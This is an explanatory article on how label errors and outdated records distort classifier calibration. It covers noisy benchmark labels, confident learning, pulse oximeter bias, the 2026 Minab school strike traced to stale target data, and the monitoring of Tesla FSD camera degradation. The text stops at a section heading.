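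Random errors in a test set make a classifier look worse than it is. *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) points out that an answer then counts as right in two cases: the label is correct and the answer matches it, or the label is wrong and the answer happens to be wrong in the same way. With ten classes and 20% random errors, a classifier that is really right 95% of the time would appear to be right

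$$0.80 \times 0.95 + \frac{0.20}{9} \times 0.05 = 0.761$$

of the time. If it was perfectly calibrated, it would seem overconfident by 19 points, and an engineer who "corrected" this would make it worse.

Hanada and Futami (2026), in *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels*, measured this damage for two-class models on four tabular datasets with simulated annotators. Ordinary temperature scaling on the noisy labels increased the true calibration error on all four. On income data, the error rose from 6.6% to 12.2%. They also show that a larger test set or a majority vote among annotators does not generally remove the bias.

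Their correction uses two error rates. If annotators log a healthy reading as "fault" with probability $a$ and a real fault as "fault" with probability $b$, then the recorded share of faults $r$ and the true share $m$ are related by

$$r = a + (b-a)\,m, \qquad \text{so} \qquad m = \frac{r-a}{b-a}$$

For readings with the leak pattern, $a = 0$, $b = 0.10$ and $r = 0.10$, which gives $m = 1$, so every such reading is a fault. With corrected labels, temperature scaling lowered the error on the income data to 3.0%. It also lowered the error on two of the other three datasets, but raised it slightly on the third.

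Estimating $a$ and $b$ is the hard part. Hanada and Futami do it by comparing several annotators, assuming that the annotators' error rates depend only on the true class and that they make mistakes independently. The factory's technicians meet neither condition. They miss leaks but not other faults, and if one can't hear a leak, the next probably can't either. The factory would have to open some of the valves to estimate $a$ and $b$.

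*LWCal* (2026) gives less weight to calibration labels that don't match the classifier's score. This makes sense when most labeling errors are random. For the leaks, it would make calibration worse, because the labels that don't match are the 10% that the technicians got right.

### Confident learning

Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, describe a way to find wrong labels using only the labels themselves and a classifier's scores:

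1. Split the data into, say, four parts. Train on three and score the fourth, then rotate, so that each example gets its scores from a classifier that did not train on it.
2. For each class, compute a threshold: the average score for that class among the examples labelled with it.
3. Build a count matrix with a row for each recorded label and a column for each likely true class. An example labelled $i$ adds 1 to row $i$, column $j$ if its score for $j$ reaches the threshold for $j$. If it reaches several thresholds, the class with the highest score gets the count. If it reaches none, leave it out.
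4. Scale each row so that it adds up to the number of examples with that label. The cells off the diagonal now estimate how many errors of each kind there are.
5. Select the suspects. The simplest choice is every example counted off the diagonal. Another is to rank the examples by the score for the recorded label minus the highest other score, and take as many from the bottom as the matrix predicts.

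In symbols, the threshold for class $j$ is

$$t_j = \frac{1}{n_j} \sum_{x \text{ labelled } j} p_j(x)$$

where $n_j$ is the number of examples labelled $j$ and $p_j(x)$ is the score of example $x$ for that class.

Suppose the threshold is 0.80 for "dog" and 0.60 for "fox". A picture labelled "fox" that scores 0.85 for "dog" counts as a probable dog. One that scores 0.70 for "dog" and 0.30 for "fox" reaches neither threshold, so it isn't counted, even though the classifier's answer is "dog". If 100 pictures are labelled "fox", and 72 of them count as foxes and 8 as dogs, scaling those counts to total 100 gives 90 foxes and 10 dogs. The separate thresholds compensate for a classifier that is more confident about some classes than others.

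The method's weakness is that its scores come from a classifier trained on the suspect labels. Suppose the factory's 10,000 readings are 9,800 healthy ones, 100 leaks and 100 other faults that the technicians logged correctly. The classifier gives healthy readings a score of 0.99 for "normal", leaks 0.90 for "normal", and the other faults 0.95 for "fault". The thresholds are then about 0.99 for "normal" and 0.87 for "fault". The 90 mislabelled leaks score 0.90 for "normal" and 0.10 for "fault", below both thresholds, so the method flags none of them. The ten leaks that the technicians labelled correctly come lowest in the ranking.

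The method misses errors here because the other faults raise the "fault" threshold. If leaks were the only kind of fault, the threshold would drop to 0.10 and in theory the method would find all 90 errors. Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang prove that it can find every error under certain conditions, including that the chance of a mistake depends only on the true class. If the technicians had logged every leak as "normal", the labels would contain no evidence of the mistake.

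### Errors in ten widely used test sets

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, used confident learning to search for label errors in ten popular datasets. They then paid people on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to check the examples it flagged. Five workers reviewed each example, choosing the recorded label, the classifier's suggestion, both or neither. The recorded label counted as an error if fewer than three workers chose it. For the two largest datasets, workers checked only a sample of the flagged examples.

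| Dataset | Content | Suspects checked | Confirmed errors | Estimated error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | handwritten digits | 100 | 15 | 0.15% |
| CIFAR-10 | small photographs | 275 | 54 | 0.54% |
| CIFAR-100 | small photographs | 2,235 | 585 | 5.85% |
| Caltech-256 | photographs | 2,360 | 458 | 1.54% |
| ImageNet | photographs | 5,440 | 2,916 | 5.83% |
| QuickDraw | doodles | 2,500 | 1,870 | 10.12% |
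| 20news | forum posts | 93 | 82 | 1.09% |
| IMDB | film reviews | 1,310 | 725 | 2.90% |
| Amazon Reviews | product reviews | 1,000 | 732 | 3.90% |
| AudioSet | sound clips | 307 | 275 | 1.35% |

The average error rate is about 3.3%, which is a lower bound because workers checked only the examples that the method flagged. To see what it missed, experts reviewed 1,934 ImageNet pictures, spending 67 seconds on each label compared with the workers' 5. They found errors in 41% of the flagged pictures and 16% of the others, which would put ImageNet's error rate near 20%. But in most of the unflagged pictures with errors, both suggested labels applied. Only 3.2% of the unflagged pictures clearly belonged to the other suggested class.

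Correcting the labels hardly changed the ranking of 34 ImageNet networks on the test set as a whole. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller then looked only at the 1,428 pictures for which most workers had agreed on a different label. On these pictures, NASNet-large ranked first by the original labels but 29th by the corrected ones, while the much smaller ResNet-18 went from last to first. NASNet-large reproduced the original wrong label for 20% of the pictures, and ResNet-18 for 7%. The cause might be training on wrong labels, or years of choosing network designs by their scores on this test set.

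These pictures are not a neutral sample, because the suspected errors and the suggested corrections both came from the scores of one network, a ResNet-50. Still, the reversal could matter for data with more errors. ResNet-18 would be more accurate than ResNet-50 on the corrected labels if such pictures made up 9% of the test set instead of 2.9%.

*Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) found that the label errors identified in CIFAR-10 by confident learning, an automatic search method, did not match the ones people recognised.

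### Driving data

*Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (Penquitt, Klees and colleagues, 2026) relabelled four image datasets, with at least 11 human annotators judging each object. In KITTI, a dataset of street scenes, the number of labelled objects rose from 39,597 to 63,348. Many of the added objects were tiny or lay in regions that the original annotators had deliberately skipped. Among objects at least 40 pixels high with a clear class, missing objects equalled 2.4% of the original total, badly placed boxes 5.5% and wrong classes 1.2%.

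Missing labels can make a detector's calibration look worse or better than it is. If a detector finds a pedestrian whom the annotators overlooked, the test counts the detection as a false alarm, and the detector looks overconfident. If annotators regularly overlook distant pedestrians, the detector can learn to treat them as background, and the test will score this as correct because its labels omit distant pedestrians too.

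*Learning to Detect Label Errors by Making Them* (2025) describes a detection method trained on deliberately inserted errors and reports that it outperforms earlier methods on both simulated and real errors. But Penquitt and colleagues found that current methods that do well on simulated errors struggle to find real ones.

In lidar data, the mistakes follow a more regular pattern. A lidar sensor measures distances with laser pulses, and a rotating one takes about 100 milliseconds to scan its surroundings. In that time a car at 30 metres per second moves 3 metres. Annotators draw a box around the laser points and record it as the car's position at one reference time, although the laser may have hit the car earlier or later. *Correcting and Quantifying Systematic Errors in 3D Box Annotations for Autonomous Driving* (Justo Miro, af Klinteberg and colleagues, 2026) uses the cars' estimated motion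 to correct the boxes in ten sequences from each of three datasets. The original boxes were misplaced by up to 2.5 metres, mostly along the direction of travel, and the errors grew with speed.

To estimate the effect on benchmarks, they shifted the test boxes of one dataset, Argoverse 2, by random errors of a similar size. A leading detector's average precision, a standard score out of 100, fell from 30.5 to 26.0, a drop larger than its 2.3-point lead over the previous best detector. Unlike these random shifts, the real errors are systematic and probably occur in the training data too. A detector could therefore learn to put fast cars in the wrong place without lowering its test score, even though the laser points may be clean.

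### Labels from a biased instrument

Sometimes the label comes from an instrument. A pulse oximeter clips onto a finger, shines red and infrared light through it, and estimates how much of the blood's haemoglobin is carrying oxygen. A blood sample from an artery gives a more reliable figure but requires a needle. A hospital training a classifier to warn of low oxygen will have far more oximeter readings than blood tests, so it may use the readings as labels.

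Sjoding and colleagues (2020) compared pulse oximeter readings with arterial saturation in about 10,000 patients, according to *Improving the Accuracy and Equity of Pulse Oximeters*. They counted cases of "occult hypoxemia", which *A review of the effect of skin pigmentation on pulse oximeter accuracy* defines as an arterial saturation below 88% when the oximeter shows 92% to 96%. *Racial effects on Masimo pulse oximetry* reports that they found such cases nearly three times as frequently in Black patients as in White patients. It also notes that they pooled devices from several manufacturers, so the figure doesn't show how any one model performs.

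Later studies mostly found a gap too, though its size varied. *Association of Race With Pulse Oximetry Accuracy in Hospitalized Children* reports occult hypoxemia in 9.6% of readings from Black children and 5.8% from White children. The oximeters read too high by an average of 4.3 points in Black children and 3.5 in White children. According to the review of skin pigmentation, one study of infants found a smaller difference, 9.2% against 7.7%, and another study was an exception to the pattern.

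An oximeter can check whether the pulse is strong and regular and whether the finger is moving, but these checks miss the bias because a reading several points too high can come from a steady pulse. Suppose a patient's arterial saturation is 86% and the oximeter shows 93%. This patient will be labeled "normal" in the hospital's training data, and in its test data too if they come from the same devices. Only the blood tests would reveal the error, because even if the hospital checked calibration separately for Black and White patients, each group's scores would agree with its own oximeter readings.

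Subtracting a fixed amount from Black patients' readings would not be enough. *Racial bias and reproducibility in pulse oximetry among medical and surgical inpatients* reports that, in US veterans' hospitals, these readings were less consistent as well as more biased. Even when an earlier reading had agreed well with a blood test, a later normal reading was weaker evidence of normal blood oxygen for Black patients than for White patients. The systematic review *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Occult Hypoxemia Prevalence and Clinical Outcomes* concludes that the difference in missed cases is likely real, but that there is too little evidence for firm conclusions about disparities in the resulting harm.

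The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) first warned about the accuracy of pulse oximeters in 2021, according to Healthcare Dive. In January 2025 it published draft guidance on how manufacturers should test new devices, citing concerns about skin pigmentation (Federal Register, 2025). It also recommended that manufacturers of devices already on the market check whether they work equally well across skin tones and submit the data. The draft is not binding and would replace guidance from 2013 once final. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that the guidance was still a draft in October 2026, when the FDA listed finalising it among its second-tier priorities for the fiscal year ending in September 2027. The agency will publish second-tier documents only if resources permit.

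Some wearables that estimate blood oxygen may fall outside the FDA's device rules. Mondaq's *FDA Updates Two Digital Health Final Guidance Documents* explains that, under a January 2026 update, they may count as "general wellness" products if their readings are validated and presented in relation to sleep, activity or similar matters. The FDA has not made clear what validation it expects.

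## The Minab school strike and out-of-date target records

A label can be right when someone records it and become wrong later. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war with Iran, a US Tomahawk cruise missile struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. The building had once belonged to the neighbouring naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), and US target data still classed it as military. On 11 March, the New York Times (2026) reported that officers at US Central Command, the headquarters in charge of the war, had set the strike's coordinates using outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), according to a preliminary military investigation.

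By late September 2026 the Pentagon had still not released the investigation. Satellite images confirm the changes to the building, but most of what the public knows about the military's internal mistakes comes from anonymous officials. Cohen writes in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, a July CNN report, that investigators gave their findings to Central Command in April. A US official told CNN that the delay since then was for further examination, because the failures went back years and involved many layers.

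The number of deaths is also uncertain. In the table, the figure from Iranian officials comes from The New York Times, and the figure from UN and Iranian officials comes from Livingstone. Both were published in March. The other two figures come from Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*, published in July.

| Who gave the figure | Killed |
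|---|---|
| Iranian officials | at least 175, most of them children |
| UN and Iranian officials | at least 168, more than 100 of them under 12 |
| Amnesty International | 156, including 120 children |
| Iranian state media | at least 168 children and 14 teachers |

168 appears as the total in one row and as the number of children in another, so someone may have confused the two. In a U.S. Senate letter (2026) demanding the investigation's findings, 25 senators cited about 120 children and at least 175 people in all. They wrote that, if these figures are right, no U.S. military incident since 1991 has killed more civilians.

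### How the record went out of date

Satellite images from 2013 show the school building and the base in one compound. By 2016 a fence separated them and the school had its own entrance. The New York Times found other changes in the images: watchtowers near the building were gone, the walls had been painted blue and pink, and there were three public entrances and a sports field. The school also had a website or other online presence for years, according to *When Intelligence Fails*, Just Security's legal analysis of the strike.

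In 2019 an intelligence analyst noticed that the site had changed and recorded this in a digital tool. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times investigation, explains that the tool had no link to the official database the military uses to develop targets. The note therefore never reached the commanders. Analysts reviewed the site several more times, but nobody updated the database.

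That database, the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry. Its replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020. In the mid-2010s, some target data for Syria were already 10 or 20 years old.

Reports differ on the age of the Minab data. The Decoder, citing The New York Times, says the imagery was seven years old, while CNN's sources described records more than ten years old. Both could be true if the first figure refers to the picture and the second to the database entry. In that case, the satellite took the picture around 2019, about three years after the fence appeared. The classification was already wrong by then, and a careful look at even this old picture might have exposed the error.

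The US military had made a similar mistake in 1999, when it bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade during the Kosovo war and killed three Chinese citizens. According to The New York Times, the CIA had used outdated maps and wrongly identified the building as the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. Military planners assumed that the CIA had verified the site. George Tenet, the CIA's director, told Congress that database maintenance had suffered because the workforce was spread thin.

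### Warnings about old intelligence

On 7 July 2026, CNN reported that the targeting system had displayed warnings about old data. Harici's *Senior US military officers ignored system alerts on obsolete targets* (2026) summarises the report in detail. According to three people familiar with the decisions, automatic messages in the databases flagged the intelligence on certain Iranian targets as years out of date and in need of rechecking. A target could go on a strike list only with a senior officer's approval, and senior commanders approved some of these targets anyway. Two of the sources said that the commanders did so to save time and that these approvals contributed directly to the strike on the school.

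Analysts had thousands of targets to update before the war and could not finish. They began with moving targets and sites that posed an immediate threat to US forces. Fixed sites had a lower priority, so nobody refreshed the record of the IRGC base beside the school. This order made some sense, because a record of a missile launcher's position can be useless within hours. But a building can change its use without moving, and even a slow rate of change adds up over ten years.

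According to CNN, the warnings concerned the age of the intelligence, which is easy to calculate and applied to many targets at once. The analyst's note concerned this particular site, but it was in a system that the commanders did not see. An officer with only the age warning could not tell which old records were wrong. The public reports don't give the number of records that carried a warning. If most did, a yes-or-no warning would have been little help in deciding which to check first.

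The military had other ways to catch the error. When DIA data are old, intelligence officers are supposed to verify them with satellite images or other data from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. An optional step called target vetting also checks the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether anyone requested this vetting. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a new campaign would be unthinkable.

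Human Rights Watch's *Iran* points out that the laws of war require an attacker to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. How much is feasible depends on the time and resources available. Just Security argues that data many years old would hardly meet this standard for a fixed site when ordinary satellite images showed that it had become civilian.

### The disagreement over AI's role

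No public evidence shows that any system attached a confidence score to this target. In the Air Force experiment, by contrast, a general gave a figure for the program's confidence. The reports on Minab describe a database entry that labelled the building military, with no indication of how likely the label was to be right.

In an early account, The New York Times reported that investigators had considered whether AI was at fault, but officials thought human error was a more likely cause than new technology. A week later, Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, gave a similar account based on former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign. The base was probably on a list of fixed targets that people had compiled over decades, whereas the military mostly used AI to identify unknown or moving targets. Albergotti adds that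 AI might even have prevented the strike, because comparing old and new images, or simply searching the internet, could have revealed the school.

The military did use AI in the campaign, however. Its main targeting software, Palantir's Maven Smart System, combines satellite images, radar and other intelligence, and can suggest and rank targets. It included Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, which suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, according to The Decoder. Public reporting does not establish that the school was one of them. Maven's accuracy figures measure how well it recognizes objects in images, not whether an old label still applies.

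Later reports described a larger role for AI. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* summarises a Bloomberg account of the unreleased investigation. In that account, officials listed heavy reliance on AI-enabled systems among the failures, along with outdated intelligence, the wrong classification and rushed schedules. Bloomberg also reported in September that some staff had expected Maven to catch outdated intelligence. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data.

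These accounts are compatible. People could have created the bad record and failed to correct it, while others trusted it more because it had passed through modern software. Just Security suggests that AI may have given old data "a false aura of analytical confidence". Palantir may well be right that it did not supply the data, but any users who thought Maven checked the data's age would have had less reason to check it themselves. Without the full investigation, it is hard to know how much this expectation mattered at Minab.

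### A simple model of ageing records

A confidence score can take the age of a record into account if someone estimates how often such records become wrong. Suppose that a classifier examined a satellite image seven years ago and labelled a building "military" with a confidence of 0.98. Suppose also that 5% of such buildings change use each year. Both numbers are invented. After one year 95% of the buildings still have the same use, after two years 95% of those, and so on. After seven years the share is

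$$0.95^7 \approx 0.70$$

For the label to be right today, it must have been right at the start and the building must not have changed since. The probability of both is

$$0.98 \times 0.95^7 \approx 0.68$$

In general, with a confidence score $s$, a yearly rate of change $r$ and an observation $t$ years old, the label is still right with probability $s(1-r)^t$. This calculation makes several assumptions:

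- The classifier was calibrated for images of this kind.
- The rate of change is the same every year and for every building in the group, and does not depend on the confidence score.
- Any change of use makes the label wrong. A barracks that becomes a depot would not count as a change, because it is still military.
- No building changes back.

The formula also leaves out labels that were wrong at first but became right when the building changed. In the example, they could add at most 0.02 × 0.30, or 0.006.

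The result depends heavily on the rate of change. The table shows what remains of a score of 0.98 at three invented rates.

| Age of the observation | 1% change a year | 5% change a year | 10% change a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| 3 years | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.71 |
| 7 years | 0.91 | 0.68 | 0.47 |
| 10 years | 0.89 | 0.59 | 0.34 |

With a threshold of 0.90, a record would need to be checked again after about 20 months if 5% of buildings change each year, but only after eight and a half years if 1% do. Temperature scaling could not replace this adjustment, because it ignores a record's age. A database label without a score is no safer, because users who treat it as certain are in effect giving it a score of 1 that never falls. In the model, even a label that was certainly right at first has only a 70% chance of being right after seven years if 5% of buildings change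 each year.

Analysts could estimate the real rate by checking a random sample of old records against new images. If they checked 200 seven-year-old records and found that 60 of the buildings had changed use, 70% would be unchanged, and the yearly rate would be

$$r = 1 - 0.70^{1/7} \approx 0.05$$

An average rate can still be wrong for a particular building. If half the buildings on a list change use at 1% a year and the other half at 9%, the 5% average gives every seven-year-old record the same 0.68. The correct figures are 0.91 for the stable half and 0.51 for the other. A building at the edge of a base may be easier to convert to civilian use than a missile silo, so it would make sense to estimate their rates separately.

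None of these numbers is an estimate for the Minab school. The model also assumes that the label was probably right on the date of the observation. If the Minab imagery was from 2019, measuring the label's age from that year would have overstated its reliability, because the building had stopped being part of the base by 2016.

### Three dates on one record

To use the formula, one needs to know when the clock started. A database record can have at least three dates:

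- the time of observation, when a satellite or a person saw the site
- the time of entry, when someone put the information into the database
- the time of the last review, when someone last confirmed the record

The age in the formula should be the time since the observation that supports the label. In an invented example, a satellite photographed a site in February 2016, a clerk entered the label in February 2019 and an analyst reviewed it in January 2026. With an original score of 0.98 and a 5% yearly rate of change, the score in February 2026 is 0.59 if age is counted from the observation, 0.68 if counted from the entry and 0.98 if counted from the review. A screen that showed only "last reviewed: January 2026" would make a ten-year-old observation look almost new.

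The reviews at Minab could have had this effect. Senator Kaine (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that after the analyst raised concerns in 2019, the school "continued to be revalidated" as a legitimate target. If the software had counted a record's age from its latest review, each revalidation would have reset that age to zero. CNN's report that the databases gave warnings about old intelligence suggests that reviews left at least some of their dates unchanged.

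A review makes a record more reliable only if it could have revealed a change. Imagine 1,000 seven-year-old records that were all correct at first. At a rate of 5% a year, about 700 of the buildings still have the same use and 300 do not. An analyst who compares each record with a new image might notice 80% of the changes, without raising any false alarms. This analyst removes 240 of the wrong records and confirms the other 760, of which 700 are right. A confirmed record is now right with probability

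$$\frac{700}{760} \approx 0.92$$

For a label with an original score of 0.98, this would raise the probability from 0.68 to about 0.90. An analyst who only rereads the old file notices none of the changes and confirms all 1,000 records, giving each a new review date even though its probability of being right is still only 0.70.

The date of the newest image can mislead for the same reason. Satellite images from December 2025 showed dozens of children playing in the Minab schoolyard, but a new image makes the target record more reliable only when someone compares it with the label. Until then, the classification is still old, and software that uses the image's date for it would report that it is about two months old.

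The timing of reviews matters too. Reader Supported News' *Trump Relied on Unverified Intelligence to Blame Iran for Deadly School Strike* quotes a former senior defense official as saying that after a building enters the database as a possible target, analysts might not review it again until the military considers a strike. They then have to check many records at once, when they have the least time. Albergotti's sources described a further human check in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike. Without a comparison of old and new images, these reviewers would have had little reason to doubt that the site was military.

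### Changes since the strike

Central Command has since made dozens of changes to the Maven Smart System with Palantir and the Pentagon's Maven office, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which summarises a Bloomberg report from September 2026. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian. Central Command also uses more public information about civilian activity and has strengthened its procedures for reviewing and updating planned targets before a strike.

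These changes address the failure to connect information about the school with its target record. A comparison with public maps or the school's online pages might have flagged the building even though the analyst's note was in a separate system. But Maven still can't correct outdated entries in the official databases. If an analyst resolves a warning in Maven and nobody changes the original entry, the same error could return the next time someone uses that entry.

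A new warning would also need a different response from the one in February, when commanders could approve targets despite existing warnings. Pentagon officials stress that people still decide whether to strike and that Maven neither selects nor removes targets on its own. It is not publicly known whether a senior officer can still approve a target without resolving a warning about its age. A stricter rule would keep such a target off the strike list until someone had compared a recent image with the record. This would take time, and the military would have to decide in advance which targets, if any, were urgent enough for an exception.

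Newer data alone would not guarantee a right answer. NDTV's *AI Models Regularly Misidentify Civilians As Military Targets In Tests* reports that in a test by Vals, an independent AI evaluator, Claude Opus 5.5 marked the school as a military target in 22 of 32 trials on satellite images taken as recently as 2025.

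## Tesla's warning that its cameras cannot see

At Minab, commanders approved targets despite warnings about old data. Warnings can also come too late or not at all. The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), is investigating whether this happened in nine Tesla crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust.

The cars were using Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver-assistance system that steers, brakes and accelerates but requires the driver to watch the road and be ready to take over. FSD uses only cameras to view the road. Tesla's cars used to combine cameras with radar, which detects objects by their radio echoes and works in glare and fog. When Tesla began to drop the radar in mid-2021, it developed a "degradation detection system" and sent it to new and existing cars as a software update. This quality monitor is meant to detect when the camera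 images have become too poor for FSD and alert the driver early enough to respond.

The investigation concerns only conditions the car cannot correct for by itself, such as fog, dust and strong glare. By contrast, wipers can clear ordinary rain from the glass, headlights deal with darkness, and a camera can adjust its exposure to some bright light.

### The findings of March 2026

NHTSA began a preliminary evaluation in October 2024, after reports of four crashes. It closed the evaluation on 18 March 2026 with a summary, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), and the same day began an engineering analysis of about 3.2 million vehicles. The agency has to complete this analysis before it can seek a recall, according to KSL's *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes*, a Reuters report.

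By then the investigators had counted nine crashes, in which one person died and another was injured. The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023. InsideEVs' *'All This Just For a Waymo To Drive Better'* reports that it killed a pedestrian near Rimrock, Arizona.

In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the system either failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras or alerted the driver only immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers revealed more crashes in similar surroundings, where the system again either failed to detect the problem or alerted the driver too late for them to react. In each of these, FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or had never detected it.

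Tesla started work on an update to the monitor on 28 June 2024, the day after it submitted its report of the fatal crash to the regulator. Tesla estimated that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it, which does not necessarily mean it would have prevented them. The estimate implies that the other six would have happened much as they did. In March, NHTSA did not yet know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had received it. The agency has concerns about both the original system and the updated one.

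NHTSA has not found that the cars are defective. In its latest letter to Tesla, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), the agency still refers to an "alleged defect". Nine crashes also do not give a failure rate, because the agency has not published how often the monitor warned drivers in time. The count may be too low, because Tesla described gaps in its data that kept it from identifying all crashes with FSD in use. Investigators are looking at six more incidents that may be related.

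The letter, dated 2 July 2026, contains 24 requests for information, with answers due on 12 August. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of them, including those about alert thresholds and false alarms. The engineering analysis was still under way in October, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026).

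Tesla's detailed position may never become public. In its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024), a letter about its first set of answers, Tesla asked NHTSA to keep the marked material confidential "in perpetuity". It argued that competitors could use the material to improve their own vehicles, and that others could use it to smear Tesla's brand.

### Direct photon counting

Tesla's public position is that glare does not blind its cameras. On an earnings call in April 2025, an analyst asked chief executive Elon Musk how a car with only cameras would cope with sun glare, fog and dust. Musk answered that Tesla uses "direct photon count", according to Rev's transcript, *Tesla Q1 2025 Earnings Call* (2025).

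In an ordinary digital camera, a sensor measures the light at each pixel, and an image signal processor converts those measurements into a picture. Musk said that when the camera points at the sun, this processing washes out the picture and adds noise. Tesla's software skips the processor and uses the sensor's measurements directly. Musk said this lets the car drive "pretty much straight at the sun" and see slightly better than the average person in fog. Tesla North's *Tesla FSD AI Demonstrates Superhuman Vision Through Blinding Sun Glare* (2026) describes two images of the same scene that Musk posted in May 2026. One was washed out, and the other clearly showed cars and lane markings.

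Skipping the processor could well help with some glare. Suppose a sensor measures brightness on a scale from 0 to 4,095, and the processor turns everything above 3,500 into plain white. A car at 3,600 against a road at 3,900 disappears from the picture, but a program that receives the raw numbers can still distinguish them. If the glare is so strong that both reach 4,095, the sensor loses the difference and no later step can recover it. Fog scatters the light before it reaches the camera. The two images don't show how often each of these happens on the road.

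Other statements from Tesla are more cautious. In the owner's manual, under *Full Self-Driving (Supervised) Limitations*, the company warns that direct sun and fog "can significantly degrade performance". Futurism reports that Ross Gerber, a Tesla investor turned critic, posted a photo taken while driving towards the sun with FSD version 14.2.1.25. An alert on the screen read "Take Over Immediately" and gave the reason as "Front camera blocked or blinded". The monitor did warn the driver in that case, but it is not clear whether Gerber's car used photon counting.

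NHTSA has asked Tesla which hardware and software versions have the feature, what tests the company has run in poor visibility, and whether photon counting would have improved detection in each crash.

### Why a blinded camera looks like an empty road

An image classifier always gives an answer with a score, even if that score is badly calibrated on corrupted pictures. An object detector may give no answer, because it scores many boxes that might contain something and outputs only those that reach a cut-off. The table shows invented scores for a detector with a cut-off of 0.50.

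| Scene | Highest score for a vehicle | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Car ahead, clear air | 0.94 | one car |
| Car ahead, moderate glare | 0.31 | nothing |
| Car ahead, heavy glare | 0.03 | nothing |
| Empty road, clear air | 0.03 | nothing |

The software that chooses the car's speed receives the same empty list in the last three scenes. In moderate glare, the cut-off discards useful evidence, because 0.31 is ten times the usual score for an empty road. In heavy glare, the score provides no such evidence.

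Becker and colleagues describe this as silent failure, and the detector is often highly confident that nothing is there.

Tesla has not published how its detector works, so we cannot tell from this general explanation of detectors what went wrong in the nine crashes. But it would explain why a car might keep driving at full speed towards a vehicle that it has stopped detecting or never detected.

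Video can reveal some of these failures. If the list contained a car 40 metres ahead a moment ago and is now empty, a tracking program can flag the disappearance as a possible error, since cars rarely disappear so suddenly. This doesn't work for a car that the detector never found. Radar could help in both cases, because an echo from a place where the cameras detect nothing suggests that either the radar or the camera system is wrong.

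NHTSA's investigation covers Tesla's reasons for giving up radar. The agency has asked for all material related to an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which it thinks bears on the company's understanding of the limits of cameras. In Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe*, Fred Lambert argues that the document almost certainly shows radar detecting things that cameras miss, but he is guessing from the title because the contents are not public. Lambert also quotes private messages in which Musk accepted that cameras with high-resolution radar would be better than cameras alone, but wrote that no such radar existed when Tesla gave up radar and that ordinary radar added more noise than information. Lambert replies that high-resolution radars did exist then and are now common.

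### A separate factor for the image

Becker and colleagues propose to judge the image separately from the detector's answer. If $x$ is the image, $y$ the detector's output and $\mathcal{D}$ its training data, they write

$$P_{\text{deg}}(y \mid x, \mathcal{D}) = P(y \mid x, \mathcal{D}) \cdot P_{\text{deg}}(x)$$

The first factor on the right is the detector's ordinary confidence in its output. The second factor represents whether the image is in acceptable condition, whatever it shows.

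Suppose a detector outputs an empty list with a confidence of 0.97. If the image is clear and the second factor is 0.99, the product is 0.96. If glare lowers the second factor to 0.10, the product is about 0.10. This low product means that the empty list is hardly any evidence of an empty road, not that there is a 90% chance of a car ahead.

In practice, Becker and colleagues do not calculate the second factor as a probability. They use their damage score, which measures how far an image is from the average clean one. Their added network turns each image into a list of numbers $z(x)$, scaled to length 1, and $\mu$ is the average of these lists for clean images. The score is

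$$S_{\text{deg}}(x) = 1 - z(x) \cdot \mu$$

The dot product is largest when the two lists point in the same direction, so the score is low for clean images and rises as the damage gets worse. The monitor accepts an image if $S_{\text{deg}}(x)$ is at or below a threshold $\tau$, and otherwise gives a warning.

Engineers can choose $\tau$ without any examples of failures. They compute the score for a set of clean images and decide what false alarm rate they can tolerate. For a rate of 1%, they set $\tau$ so that 1% of the clean images score above it. They may have to repeat this if they change the camera. If Tesla's photon counting changes the data that its monitor receives, the company would probably need to do something similar. NHTSA has asked whether Tesla adjusted its thresholds for this reason.

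A threshold chosen this way sets the false-alarm rate on clean images. It doesn't measure the danger of images that score above it, because the score is not a calibrated prediction of failure.

The monitor runs as a separate branch beside the detector because the detector should learn to find cars despite blur and noise, while the monitor has to respond to the blur and noise. The monitor was trained on everyday photographs but also worked on KITTI's street scenes without further training, with an AUROC of 94.2 out of 100 at the lightest level of artificial damage and 98.5 at the heaviest. It did less well with real weather on one collection of driving images, but on another it distinguished dense fog from normal weather with an AUROC of 91, or 97 if its training had included simulated weather.

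### How thresholds hide uncertainty

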